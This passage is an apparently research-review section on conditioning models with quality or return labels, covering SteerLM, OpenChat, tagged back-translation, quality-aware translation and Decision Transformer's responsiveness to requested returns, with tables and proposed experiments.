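Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five levels in *HelpSteer2* and put more effort into the ratings. At least three people rated each reply for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team discarded half of all ratings. Better guidelines and the removal of unreliable ratings raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.43.

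The five attributes supply fewer than five independent signals. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94 in this data, so a label for one adds little to a label for the other. Coherence averaged 3.6 out of 4 because modern models rarely write incoherently, so a model trained on these replies has few examples from which to learn what a low coherence label means.

The same work provides indirect evidence on how conditional training is affected when data quality becomes more uniform. SteerLM training raised the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of multi-part requests, from 6.75 to 7.44 with Open Assistant's uneven, volunteer-written conversations and from 7.96 to 8.17 with a dataset written mostly by strong models. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the second dataset's uniformly high quality, but a higher starting score also leaves less room for improvement, and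 neither comparison swaps labels. Uniform quality could also explain Cui and colleagues' smaller gains on curated data.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also point out that SteerLM's training doesn't check whether a reply matches its requested label. Their remedy, SteerLM 2.0, uses Bayes' rule for quality tokens to calculate how probable each reply should be under the requested ratings. The trained SteerLM model writes ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts. A reply then counts for more in further training if the reward model's ratings for it match the requested ones, and for less if the SteerLM model already writes it too often.

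The method also turns each predicted score into a probability for every level, so a reply near the border between two levels counts partly towards both. If the levels are equal fifths of the scale, a reply with a score in the exact middle gets level 2 with a probability of about two thirds, and the neighbouring levels share the rest.

Two rounds of SteerLM 2.0 raised the MT-Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28. Scores on two other tests of helpfulness did not improve, and the team had used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. More importantly for insensitivity, the extra training used only one set of requested ratings, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and the other two at 2. This training could teach the model to follow that request more closely, but it included no requests for low-quality responses.

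The value of 2 for complexity and verbosity was chosen by trying different labels at inference. *HelpSteer* had set both to 4, but replies in the new data were three times as long, and 4 now gave worse results than 2. The same label now corresponded to a different kind of reply. Users who keep an old setting after a developer changes the data may therefore get replies they didn't ask for, even if the model follows its labels well.

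*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which replaces numerical ratings with written comments, reports that an independent version of SteerLM moved far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. The model trained with the paper's own method did neither. The SteerLM training differed from the original in several respects, including the source of the replies, so the failure may not be typical.

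### OpenChat and the source of the text

The simplest of the three systems has no scorer. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared. GPT-4 had written the replies in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 had written the rest. The label records exactly which model wrote the replies, but it is a noisy guide to quality because GPT-3.5 sometimes answers well and GPT-4 sometimes answers badly.

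Each GPT-3.5 conversation counted only a tenth as much in training as a GPT-4 one. Wang, Cheng and colleagues derive this weight from a reinforcement learning objective whose best solution is

π*(y | x, c) ∝ π_c(y | x, c) exp(r_c / β),

where c is the source, π_c is the distribution of its replies and r_c is its reward. But every reply from the same source has the same reward, so the exponential is a constant and cancels out. A perfect model would imitate GPT-4 under one label and GPT-3.5 under the other, whatever the weights.

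The weights can still help an imperfect model by making the two labels about equally important. The GPT-4 label applies to 9% of the conversations, so without the weights the label's entropy is 0.42 bit per conversation. The weights raise the effective entropy to close to 1 bit by counting the 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations as 6,400.

The table gives average win rates against older OpenAI models on three benchmarks.

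| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 77.3% |
| Labels only | 74.0% |
| Weights only | 60.5% |
| Neither | 52.7% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8% |

Removing the labels lowered the score by 16.8 points, compared with only 3.3 for removing the weights. The model trained with labels also beat the one trained only on GPT-4's conversations, so the weaker replies were useful once labels distinguished them from GPT-4's. Quark's lower bins seem to have helped in a similar way, by preserving variety.

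In the swap test, Wang, Cheng and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 label with the GPT-3.5 label at inference. Performance fell substantially, which confirms that the model used its labels. They also found that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of conversation formed separate groups, while those of a model trained without labels were mixed. This second result is less informative, because the labelled conversations already contain different words.

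Repeating the label at every turn of the conversation also worked much better than stating it once at the beginning. Wang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that models follow an early instruction less reliably as the context grows. Castillo and colleagues label text even more often during fine-tuning. They give each turn its own segment and split longer turns into pieces of about 64 tokens, each with its own features. They also add 140 million tokens of synthetic conversations that demonstrate steering, which trains the model to follow its labels in the format users will encounter.

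To see how much data each label needs, Wang, Cheng and colleagues removed up to 40% of one class at a time. Performance declined only modestly, but it fell further when they removed GPT-4 conversations, even though 40% of that class is about 2,400 conversations, compared with about 25,600 for GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 class was rarer, but its label was also the one used in the benchmark prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from the value of good examples. Measuring the output under both labels would have helped separate them.

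### Two, five and ten levels

In all three original systems, the output changed in the expected direction when the label changed.

| System | Levels | What sets the level | Labels compared at inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | 2 | Source of the reply | Both | Much worse replies under the GPT-3.5 label |
| Quark | 5 | Equal shares of the model's own writing | All 5 | Toxicity in the right order throughout training |
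| SteerLM | 10 for each of 7 attributes | Predicted human ratings | 4 of the 10 toxicity levels | Average toxicity from 0.063 to 0.104 |

The methods differ in much more than the number of levels, so their results don't show that five levels work and ten are too many. Quark puts the same number of examples in each bin, while SteerLM's top toxicity levels may be nearly empty. Quark adjusts one score at a time, whereas SteerLM's toxicity label competes with six others. Quark also keeps training on new text generated with its top token, while SteerLM does this only once and OpenChat doesn't do it at all.

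The outcomes aren't on a common scale either. Quark's toxicity probability is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation in 25, which magnifies small differences in how often single continuations are toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, a probability of 0.52 would mean that 2.9% of continuations were toxic. SteerLM's figures average the scores of individual replies, and OpenChat's are win rates. The models also differ in size, from GPT-2 to one with 43 billion parameters.

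Only Quark varied the number of bins while holding everything else fixed, and it measured only the top token. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled this gap. A direct test could train three otherwise identical models on the same scored pool, divided into two equal bins for the first, five for the second and ten for the third. The top two of ten bins contain the same texts as the top one of five, so an experimenter could compare the ten-bin model's average score across its top two tokens with the five-bin model's average score under its top token. If both models had learned their labels perfectly, these averages would match, so a lower average from the ten-bin model would show that it had failed to learn the finer labels.

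## Translation experiments with noisy data and quality tags

Translation is a convenient task for testing labels because anyone who knows both languages can check a translation against its source sentence. The source sentence is also the prefix, and it gives little information about the quality of the translation. A translation quality label should therefore be less redundant than a toxicity label on a reply in the middle of a quarrel.

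### A tag for machine-made training pairs

Translation models learn from sentences paired with human translations, which are scarce for most languages. Back-translation produces more pairs by machine. To build an English-to-German system, researchers train a German-to-English model on the human-translated pairs, use it to translate a large amount of German text, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. Each new pair consists of a human-written German sentence and its machine-translated English version.

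Earlier researchers had found that deliberately damaging the machine-made English improved the final system, and thought this was because damaged sentences are more varied. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that the damage helps only by marking which pairs are machine-made. They put a reserved token in front of each machine-made sentence and left out the usual noise, which deletes 10% of the words, blanks out another 10% and moves the rest by up to three positions.

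The table gives their results for English to German with 24 million back-translated pairs. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 32.1 |
| With back-translations, unmarked | 33.1 |
| With back-translations, noised | 34.7 |
| With back-translations, tagged | 34.8 |
| With back-translations, noised and tagged | 34.5 |
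| Noise on human pairs and back-translations | 32.1 |
| The same, with a tag on back-translations | 33.5 |

The tag worked as well as the noise, and using both gave no further improvement. The bottom two rows best support the explanation. When the human pairs are also noisy, noise no longer distinguishes the two kinds of data and its advantage disappears, but adding a tag recovers part of the advantage.

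Unlike a tag, noise also destroys some of the source sentence, which matters more when data is scarce. For English to Romanian, with only 0.6 million human-translated sentence pairs, models trained with noised back-translations scored 32.0, compared with 32.6 for unmarked ones and 33.0 for tagged ones.

### Supplying the tag at decoding

Caswell and colleagues normally leave the tag out at decoding, because users want to translate text written by humans. When they included the tag with their largest English-to-German model, the average score fell from 33.2 to 30.3. The output also became more like the back-translated data. The share of words copied unchanged from the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the back-translations, and the share of outputs in English instead of German rose from 1.2% to 2.7%. So the model had learned what the tag stood for. However, the tag describes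 the input, while a quality token describes the text to be written.

Finer labels had much less effect. Caswell and colleagues replaced the single tag with ten, one for each year of the news text. The model performed the same as before, and asking for a particular year was only slightly associated with better scores on that year's test set. News from neighbouring years is probably too similar for the year tag to add much information.

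Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) showed in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited* that the effect of supplying the tag depends on the input. The field's standard test sets mix sentences originally written in the source language with sentences that people translated into it. Like machine output, translated text tends to be simpler and more standardised, a style known as translationese. The table shows how much adding the tag to the test sentences changed BLEU.

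| Direction and test year | Original text | Translated text |
|---|---|---|
| German to English, 2017 | −2.0 | +1.6 |
| German to English, 2018 | −2.6 | +3.4 |
| English to German, 2017 | −5.9 | +0.8 |
| English to German, 2018 | −9.6 | +1.6 |
| French to English, 2012 | −7.5 | −3.1 |
| French to English, 2015 | −4.9 | +1.4 |
| English to French, 2012 | −10.1 | −0.3 |
| English to French, 2015 | −11.1 | +3.6 |

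These effects partly cancel out when averaged over a mixed test set. The same could happen in a swap test of a quality token, where large differences in opposite directions on two kinds of prompt might average out to a small one.

The split also helps explain why the tag is useful in training. On original English text from 2014, adding untagged back-translations cut the English-to-French BLEU score from 38.2 to 26.1, while adding tagged ones raised it to 39.7. Marie and colleagues conclude that without the tag, the model overfits to machine-made input. But BLEU may exaggerate the damage. When the source is original, the reference is itself a translation, so BLEU gives higher scores to output that reads like a translation. According to *On the evaluation of machine translation systems trained with back translation*, professional translators found that back-translation improved the translation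 of original text as well.

Marie and colleagues call the tag's effect negligible when there are only 200,000 human pairs and 1 million back-translations, but in three of their four translation directions, the tag raised the score for original text on every test set, by up to 2.8 points. *HintedBT* (Ramnath, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used four quality tags instead of one and gained 3.1 points on German to English, also with 200,000 human pairs. But it used 23 million back-translations, so machine-made text outnumbered human pairs by 115 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, and marking it may have mattered more.

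### Ten bins from a learned metric

Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, tagged training pairs by quality, whereas back-translation tags record a pair's origin. They scored all 295.8 million English–German training pairs with MetricX-QE, a 2-billion-parameter model that rates a translation against its source sentence, without a reference translation. They then divided the scores into ten bins of equal size and appended the bin's number, from 0 to 9, to the source sentence. They made the bins equal because uneven ones had biased the model towards the most frequent label in preliminary experiments.

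They then varied the label at decoding, and the measured quality rose with the requested bin. Asked to translate "Needless to say, it was chaos" under label 0, the model wrote a fluent but unrelated German sentence meaning "It was a very nice day". Under label 5 it left out "Needless to say", and under label 9 the translation was nearly perfect. The label 0 output is plausibly unrelated to the source because the bottom bin contains many mismatched sentence pairs, which the model imitates.

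The table compares output generated under the top label with output from a model trained without labels. COMET is a different learned metric. The "filtered" rows show models trained on only the better part of the data, which for German was the top half by MetricX-QE score.

| Language and data | COMET, no labels | COMET, top label |
|---|---|---|
| German, all pairs | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| German, filtered | 87.0 | 87.3 |
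| Japanese, all pairs | 85.7 | 87.8 |
| Japanese, filtered | 86.2 | 87.7 |

For German, discarding the worse half of the data helped nearly as much as labelling all of it, and adding labels after filtering gained only 0.3 points more. This fits the smaller gains on uniform data in the fine-tuning studies. For Japanese, however, labelling was clearly better than filtering, and adding labels after filtering still gained 1.5 points.

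Human experts confirmed the German improvement, counting an average of 1.43 errors per translation with the top label and 1.81 without labels. The top label also did slightly better than generating 1,024 candidates and choosing the best with MetricX-QE, which left 1.50 errors. When Tomani and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on the same data, the method raised the score on a third learned metric from 77.9 to 79.2. They report no comparison of labels for that model.

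Another version put the label after the translation, so that the model rated its own output. Choosing the candidate with the highest self-assigned rating raised COMET from 85.8 to 86.5, but the experts counted 2.07 errors, slightly more than without labels (not a statistically significant difference). COMET and MetricX were trained on the same human ratings, so they may share errors, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) instead runs a separate quality estimator while the model is still generating the translation.

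Tomani and colleagues varied the number of bins only in the self-grading version. They tried 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, and most of the improvement came between 2 and 5. Ramnath and colleagues tried three to five bins of back-translated data and found four slightly better than three or five on development data, by at most 0.4 BLEU. In language model fine-tuning, *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) found similar final performance with 3, 5, 7 and 9 reward quantiles. None of these ablations measured how output differed between high and low labels.

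### Random label noise

Ramnath and colleagues provide the clearest example of deliberately corrupting quality labels on real text. They normally sorted back-translated pairs into four equal bins using LaBSE, a model that measures how close two sentences in different languages are in meaning. In one experiment they assigned the bins at random, which puts 75% of the pairs in the wrong bin and makes the labels unrelated to quality. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English, including a run with a simpler scorer based on groups of three letters.

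| Labels on back-translated pairs | Hindi | Gujarati | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| One tag for all | 30.2 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Four bins, LaBSE | 31.2 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| Four bins, three-letter scorer | 31.3 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| Four bins, random | 30.6 | 16.8 | 15.9 |

Random bins did about as well as a single tag. That makes sense, because a random bin number can still mark a pair as machine-made. For Gujarati, this marking accounts for most of the gain over unlabelled data, and correct bins add only 0.8 points. Ramnath and colleagues write that random assignment lowered all three scores, but the Tamil score rose by 0.4. Differences this small may be due to chance.

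The experiment tests only the extreme case of random labels, with no error rates between those and the normal labels. It also lacks a swap test, so the change in the gap between labels is unknown. With random bins that gap should be close to zero, even though the BLEU score hardly changed.

### Systematic scorer error

The three-letter scorer translates each back-translated sentence into English again and compares the result with the original English by groups of letters. Its scores match human ratings less closely than LaBSE's do, with rank correlations of 0.13 against 0.26 for Hindi, 0.31 against 0.40 for Gujarati and 0.25 against 0.31 for Tamil. Its errors are also systematic. Ramnath and colleagues examined Hindi examples on which the two scorers sharply disagreed. In 92 of the 101 cases where LaBSE gave the higher score, the three-letter scorer was wrong, often because the second translation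 used a synonym.

Even so, BLEU scores were 0.1 to 0.2 points higher with the weaker scorer. Both scorers may be good enough to pick out the worst pairs, which could be all the model needs. But again there is no comparison between labels, so the result doesn't show that a less accurate scorer gives equally good control.

For that comparison, the best evidence comes from *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (Riley, Caswell and colleagues, 2019). They used two classifiers of different accuracy for each language to tag training pairs whose target side looked like original writing instead of translation. They then translated the same test sentences with and without the tag. F1 combines the share of detected cases that are right with the share of real cases detected, and has a maximum of 1. The gap is the difference in BLEU between translations with and without the tag, measured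 on source sentences originally written in English.

| Target language | Classifier's F1 | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| French | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| German | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| German | 0.65 | 3.9 |

The gap shrank by 39% for French and 49% for German. A rough calculation gives similar reductions of 42% and 57%. If the two classes are equally common and a share e of each gets the wrong label, a perfect model's gap shrinks to 1 − 2e of its size with clean labels. F1 alone doesn't determine the error rate, so the calculation assumes that errors in both directions were equally common on the balanced test set, which makes e equal to 1 − F1.

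The agreement may be a coincidence, because the classifiers differ in more than accuracy. The better one was trained on German or French news and machine translations of English news, so it could partly rely on topic, which could widen the gap for the wrong reason. The weaker one was trained on the same sentences before and after a round trip through English, so it could not use topic as a clue. The share of tagged French pairs also differed, at 47% and 30%.

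BLEU also gets the direction of the effect wrong here. The French model scored 3.1 BLEU points lower on one test set when asked for natural writing, but more raters found that version more fluent (30.7%, against 24.2% for the other).

Two studies of controllable text generation touch on the same problem. *DuNST* (2022) trained a model partly on text the model had generated for each label, and too much of this text lowered the quality of the output. The experiment varied the amount of noisy data but did not report an error rate. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes a scorer trained on a forum where toxic posts contain more grammatical errors. The scorer may learn to detect bad grammar and then fail to flag grammatical insults. This scorer steers generation, but one used to label training text would make the same mistake.

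### The missing measurement

No known study measures how the swap-test gap varies with label error in a language model. Riley and colleagues come closest, with two levels of accuracy per language in a translation system. The flipped-label tests mentioned earlier used synthetic definitions and image generators.

The experiment could be small. A researcher could take equal numbers of good and bad texts, as judged by a trusted scorer, and train small models on labels of which 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% are wrong. In one series, the errors would be random. In the other, they would depend on a harmless feature, such as a mention of sport, and would affect equal numbers of good and bad texts. Three runs per condition, with both series sharing the clean runs, would require 33 models. These could start at 124 million parameters, the size Korbak and colleagues used.

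Each model would write from the same prompts under both labels, and the trusted scorer and human readers would rate the results. Without a prompt, a perfect model's gap in true quality should follow the 1 − 2e line in both series, falling to 80% of its clean size at 10% errors and 40% at 30%. A real model that falls below the line has not learned all the information in its labels. The corrupted scorer should also rate the output of the systematic series. In those ratings, a perfect model's gap would not shrink, because the labels in that series still follow exactly from the text.

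Prompts that contradict the label need a separate measurement, because the earlier noise calculation implies a larger loss there than the line predicts.

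## Control policies that ignore the requested return

Insensitivity is easy to measure in control tasks because the label and the outcome are numbers on the same scale. An experimenter can request a total reward of 4,000 from a policy (a rule for choosing actions), let it act, and add up the reward it obtains.

### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated control as a prediction problem like language modelling. They started from recorded runs and wrote each one as a sequence

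R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …,

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action taken and Rₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from step t to the end. A small GPT-style transformer learns to predict each action from recent returns, states and actions, so training is imitation of the recorded actions, whether good or bad. At run time the user supplies a high return, and after every step the program subtracts the reward just received. If the user asks for 100 and the first step earns 3, the next input is 97. Quark later adapted the idea to text with its reward tokens.

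Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with random walks on a graph, where each step before the goal earns a reward of −1. Few of the walks are short, but a model trained on them finds the shortest path when asked for the highest possible return.

They also tested a range of requested returns. Requested and obtained returns correlated strongly on every task and almost matched on three, including HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged runner earns reward for forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. Later measurements were much less favourable.

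### Requested and obtained returns

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) requested seven evenly spaced returns from each policy, covering most of the range in its training data. With Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, Decision Transformer overshot every request. Its return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero, so the policy kept collecting reward at much the same rate after reaching the requested return.

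To find out why, the researchers examined the first attention layer at the point where the model predicts an action. Most of the attention went to states and very little to returns. They concluded that information about the request almost disappears inside the network, and redesigned the network to prevent this. Their version, RADT, removes the returns from the main sequence and reintroduces them in two ways. It adds an attention step that can look only at returns, and it uses each timestep's return to scale and shift the vectors for that timestep's state and action.

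RADT cut the average gap between requested and obtained returns by 44.6% on twelve datasets from the MuJoCo physics simulator and by 65.5% on four Atari games. The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, but the detailed results support the first two figures, and the introduction's figures are close to the percentages of the error that remained. Qbert accounts for more than three quarters of the Atari improvement. The combined error on the other three games fell by about half.

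The table shows some of the MuJoCo errors, on a scale where the lowest requested return is 0 and the highest is 100. "Medium" data come from one mediocre policy, "medium-replay" data include everything a learner collected while training up to that level, and "medium-expert" data come half from a mediocre policy and half from an expert one.

| Data | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
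| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 17.0 | 10.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |

A policy that ignored the requested return would have an average error of at least 28.6 on this scale, and would reach that minimum if it always obtained a return of 50. Decision Transformer's error was higher than 28.6 on only two of the twelve datasets, the medium data for Ant and HalfCheetah. Tanaka and colleagues describe its returns on Ant's medium-replay data as constant, but its error there was only 23.2, so the policy must have responded to the request to some extent, though far too little.

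### Is low attention a cause or a symptom?

If the recent states already show which action comes next, the return is redundant, which would explain why a well-trained model gives it little attention. Attention is also an unreliable measure of influence. The "https" in Fan and colleagues' web addresses received a lot of attention but had little influence. A token with a small attention weight can also change the output a lot if its vector is large.

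RADT's success suggests that how the return enters the model matters, but its ablations are evidence against attention as the main cause. Tanaka and colleagues tested a version that kept only the attention step designed to attend solely to returns, and added its result to the other vectors. This reduced the error on the four medium-replay datasets by only 1% to 26%. Scaling and shifting alone, which involve no attention to returns, reduced it by 41% to 81%. On HalfCheetah's medium data, even the full RADT barely improved on Decision Transformer. Access to the return is evidently not enough when the return does little to help predict the actions in the data.

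Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with convolution, which combines neighbouring steps by fixed weights, so it cannot misallocate attention. In a later retest on HalfCheetah's medium data, it still responded to the requested return about as poorly as Decision Transformer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, attribute the problem to the number of return inputs instead. Successive returns-to-go differ by the reward received between them, so earlier returns add only information about past rewards. Under standard assumptions, past rewards add nothing useful to a history of observations and actions, so only the latest return matters. Their model therefore takes only observations and actions as its input sequence, and uses the latest return to scale and shift the final vector before choosing an action.

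This redesign raised the total score on nine MuJoCo datasets by about 10%, with nearly half of the gain coming from one dataset. But when Wang and colleagues kept the original design and hid the older returns, the total rose by only 0.5%. The redundant inputs were therefore mostly harmless, and the improvement came from the new route for the latest return or from other effects of the redesign. The study did not vary the requested return, so the higher scores may not mean that the policies responded to it more strongly.

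### Failing to reach a return and failing to respond

Suppose a user requests returns of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. A policy that obtains 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 misses every target, but its return rises by as much as the requested return does. A policy that obtains 4,000 each time hits one target exactly but does not respond to the request at all. An average error does not separate these two failures, which matters for the most detailed sweep so far.

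In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) requested returns in steps of 100, up to an expert's level. For HalfCheetah, the requests ran from −280 to 12,135. They ran each policy 30 times per request and computed the root mean squared error, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. They report that Decision Transformer showed almost no sensitivity to the requested return on HalfCheetah.

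However, many of these requests were far beyond the training data. The policy that produced the medium data scores only about 43, so a model trained on that data has no examples of a score of 80 to imitate. The table compares the measured errors with those of two hypothetical policies that can score at most c, the best score reported for Decision Transformer. One matches every request up to c and scores c on higher requests, which gives an error of √((100 − c)³ / 300). The other always scores c, which gives an error of √(100²/12 + (c − 50)²).

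| HalfCheetah data | Best score | Error with perfect tracking up to that score | Error with no response | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 42.6 | 25.1 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| Medium-replay | 36.6 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| Medium-expert | 86.8 | 2.8 | 46.8 | 19.8 |

On the medium data, the measured error is close to that of a policy that ignores the request. On medium-replay, the two predictions are too close together to tell whether the policy ignores it. Tanaka and colleagues kept their requests within the range of the medium-replay data and found an error of only 7.2, so it's likely that the policy does respond there and that most of the error comes from requests it can't reach. This would also reconcile the new sweep with the close match that Chen and colleagues reported on medium-replay data.

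On the medium-expert data, the model seems to follow the requested return only partly. Its error of 19.8 is below the minimum of about 29 for a policy that ignores the request, but far above that of perfect tracking. A policy with two behaviours, scoring 42.6 and 86.8, that switched when the request passed the midpoint between those scores would have an error of about 18. The data contain two kinds of run, so the model may have learned to treat a continuous request as a choice between two labels. The full response curve would show whether it did.

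### A penalty for moving the wrong way

Yang and Zhang changed the training objective. They added a critic, a separate network that estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. During training, they shift all the requested returns in a sequence by a random amount δ and compare the action the model chose before the shift, a, with the one it chooses afterwards, a′. The penalty is

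|Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)| if the estimate moved in the opposite direction to δ, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the critic's estimate for the model's action is 3,900 when the requested return is 4,000. If the requested return rises to 5,000 and the estimate for the new action is 3,700, the penalty is 200. If the estimate is 4,100 instead, there is no penalty.

The rule also doesn't penalize an action that stays the same, so a completely insensitive policy satisfies it. In practice, the two actions will rarely be worth exactly the same. Training pushes back differences in the wrong direction and leaves those in the right direction, which probably explains how a rule that permits insensitivity can still reduce it. Yang and Zhang also tried rewarding the model for widening gaps that were already in the right order, but the policies for Hopper and Walker collapsed, with Hopper's score falling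 from 102.5 to 42.9.

They tested the penalty separately from a small architectural change, a convolution inside the attention layers. The errors below are averages over nine datasets.

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 |
| With convolution | 19.3 |
| With the penalty | 12.8 |
| With both | 9.1 |

The penalty produced most of the effect, even without a special pathway for the return. This is further evidence that the original training objective does too little to make the model use the requested return.

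Some of the improvement comes from reaching higher returns. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the full method raised the best score from 42.6 to 65.3 and cut the error to 12.4. A policy that tracked requests perfectly up to 65.3 and then levelled off would have an error of 11.8. So the new policy seems to follow requests closely up to 65.3, and nearly all of its remaining error may come from requests above that.

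The method depends on its critic. When Yang and Zhang trained the critic in advance and then froze it, the average error rose to 23.1, worse than Decision Transformer without a penalty. When the requested return was low, the runner often fell in the first few steps and earned almost nothing. The full method keeps training the critic on actions the policy chooses when the requested return is raised, so that its estimates cover better behaviour than the data shows.

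Random errors in the critic did little damage to the best score. Adding strong random noise to its estimates lowered HalfCheetah's score only from 65.5 to 63.4. A systematic error would be more harmful, because the penalty would teach the policy to follow it consistently. The critic also works less well when rewards are rare. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual returns was 0.94 for Hopper, but only 0.26 in a maze that rewards the policy for reaching the goal.

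In a separate test, Yang and Zhang used the requested return to control speed. They found the best requests for the slowest and fastest target speeds by trial and error, then interpolated between them. Their policy scored −142.3 on a measure that subtracts the distance from the target speed at every step, compared with −764.6 for Decision Transformer. Over 200 steps, that is an average gap of at most 0.7 units of speed for their policy and nearly 4 for Decision Transformer. The targets were between 0 and 3, so Decision Transformer apparently could not run slowly when the target was low.

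### What the theory guarantees

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 when a policy trained this way will obtain the return a user requests. As Yang and Zhang restate the theorem, it has two main conditions. From every starting state, the recorded runs must achieve the requested return with probability at least α. The environment must also be nearly deterministic, so that each action leads to its usual next state, and to its usual reward, except with probability at most ε. With unlimited data, the average shortfall is then at most

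ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where H is the number of steps.

If ε is zero, the shortfall is also zero, however rare the requested return is in the data. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the policy falls short by at most 2.2 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the length of a HalfCheetah run, the bound is 22,000, which guarantees nothing because the maximum return is 1,000.

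A further term in the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of N, the number of training examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The term also grows as α falls, so learning rare returns takes more data. Yang and Zhang argue that their penalty reduces this term by ruling out policies that put returns in the wrong order. That lowers the upper limit on the error but does not prove that the actual error falls.

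If outcomes aren't deterministic, a policy can change its action in response to the requested return and still fail to reach that return. Suppose a policy can take a safe reward of 4 or gamble on a coin toss for 10 or nothing. Every recorded run that earned 10 contains the gamble, so a policy asked for 10 learns to gamble and earns 5 on average.

The theorem, as restated, limits only how far a policy falls short of the requested return, so it does not rule out the overshooting that Tanaka and colleagues saw in Ant. A small shortfall at a single high request also does not amount to a swap test.

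### How far the comparison with language models goes

A quality token or a requested return is less informative when the history already provides similar information. A few strides show how fast HalfCheetah is running, just as a few sentences show whether a conversation is hostile. If the training runs all come from one policy, the return adds little to the history, because the differences between runs may be largely chance. HalfCheetah's medium data, which come from one policy, are like a corpus whose texts are all of similar quality.

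Quality tokens, however, enter a model differently from requested returns. Decision Transformer divides the return by 1,000 and passes it through a linear layer, so requests for 4,000 and 4,100 become 4.0 and 4.1 and give the network almost the same input. Each quality token has its own learned vector, which can move far from the others. Even the two-decimal toxicity scores used by Prabhumoye and colleagues entered their model as separate pieces of text.

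The requested return also changes at every step, while most controlled text generation uses a constant class, as Chen and colleagues note. This should make the return harder to ignore, because a policy that is ahead of its target is then asked for less. Decision Transformer still responds poorly to it, which suggests that repeating a quality token within a document won't always make a model follow the token. Updating the request this way would also be awkward for text, because a scorer would have to rate unfinished sentences while the model was writing.

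Text has an advantage in the theory because a language model writing alone works in a deterministic environment. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text, and a fixed classifier always gives that text the same score. The coin toss corresponds to random label noise. Some texts carry the top token because a rater was generous that day, and requesting the top token can't reproduce that luck. Conversations are also less predictable, because the score may depend on what another person writes next.

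The amounts of data also differ greatly. A medium dataset has 1 million steps, which for HalfCheetah means only 1,000 runs and at most 1,000 different returns. Korbak and colleagues' toxicity corpus had almost 2,000 times as many documents as HalfCheetah has runs, and far more labels than documents. A language model therefore has far more chances to learn what its labels mean, so the almost flat response on HalfCheetah's medium data is more a warning about narrow data than a prediction about pretraining.

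Some text methods resemble the remedies for control policies. Castillo and colleagues' separate encoder keeps labels apart from the text, much as RADT keeps returns apart from states, though it is unknown whether the separation itself helps. The reward model in SteerLM 2.0 is closer to Yang and Zhang's critic, but it was used with a single set of requested ratings, while Yang and Zhang's penalty compares two requests in the same state.

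That penalty would need some adaptation for text. HalfCheetah's actions are continuous, so training can adjust them slightly in the direction the critic rates higher. Words are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly, and a reply's score usually depends on many of them. A developer could instead sample replies to the same prompt under neighbouring quality tokens, score them, and use reinforcement learning to penalise the model when the higher token produces the lower average score.
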